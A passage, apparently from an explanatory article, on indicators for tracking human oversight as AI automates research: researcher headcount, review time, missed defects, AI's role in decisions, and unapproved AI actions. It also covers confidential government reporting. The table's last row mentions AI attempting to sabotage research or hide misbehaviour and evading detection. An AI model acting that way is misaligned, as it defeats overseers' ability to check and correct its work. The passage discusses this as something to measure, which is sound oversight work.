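| Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Whether enough people remain to do the checking | May stay high until automation is almost complete |
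| How researchers divide their time | Whether they spend time reviewing AI's work | Time spent says little about quality |
| Defects in AI's work, by type of human review | How many errors get through | Companies may define defects and reviews differently |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether people still make the decisions | Staff may understate how much they rely on AI |
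| Actions that AI may take without approval | Where nobody checks beforehand | Goes out of date unless the company keeps updating it |
| AI's attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing | AI may avoid detection |

The figures are more useful together than separately. For example, if the number of researchers stays the same while AI takes more actions without approval, people may be losing influence without losing their jobs. A rise in computing's share of spending could be a similar sign. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers puts 75 per cent into computing. If it triples the computing budget and keeps every researcher, the share rises to 90 per cent.

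A company could use the defect figures to test Coxon's claim about careless checking. It would take a random sample of AI-written changes that had passed ordinary review and have experts check them again. If ordinary review had found faults in 4 per cent of the changes and the experts found faults in another 6 per cent, the ordinary reviewers would have missed at least 60 per cent of the faulty changes. Repeating this every few months would show whether the share missed rises as the number of changes grows.

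Measuring researchers' time is more awkward. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen, and acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns. A manager could use the software to find out who isn't reviewing enough code, or who has been talking to METR. Reporting only averages, as Chan and colleagues propose, would reduce that risk if managers couldn't see the individual records.

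Companies are unlikely to volunteer the most revealing figures, since a high rate of missed defects would embarrass them and details of major decisions could help a competitor. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. The officials receiving the reports would need enough knowledge of AI research to recognise a misleading number and the authority to ask for the records behind it.
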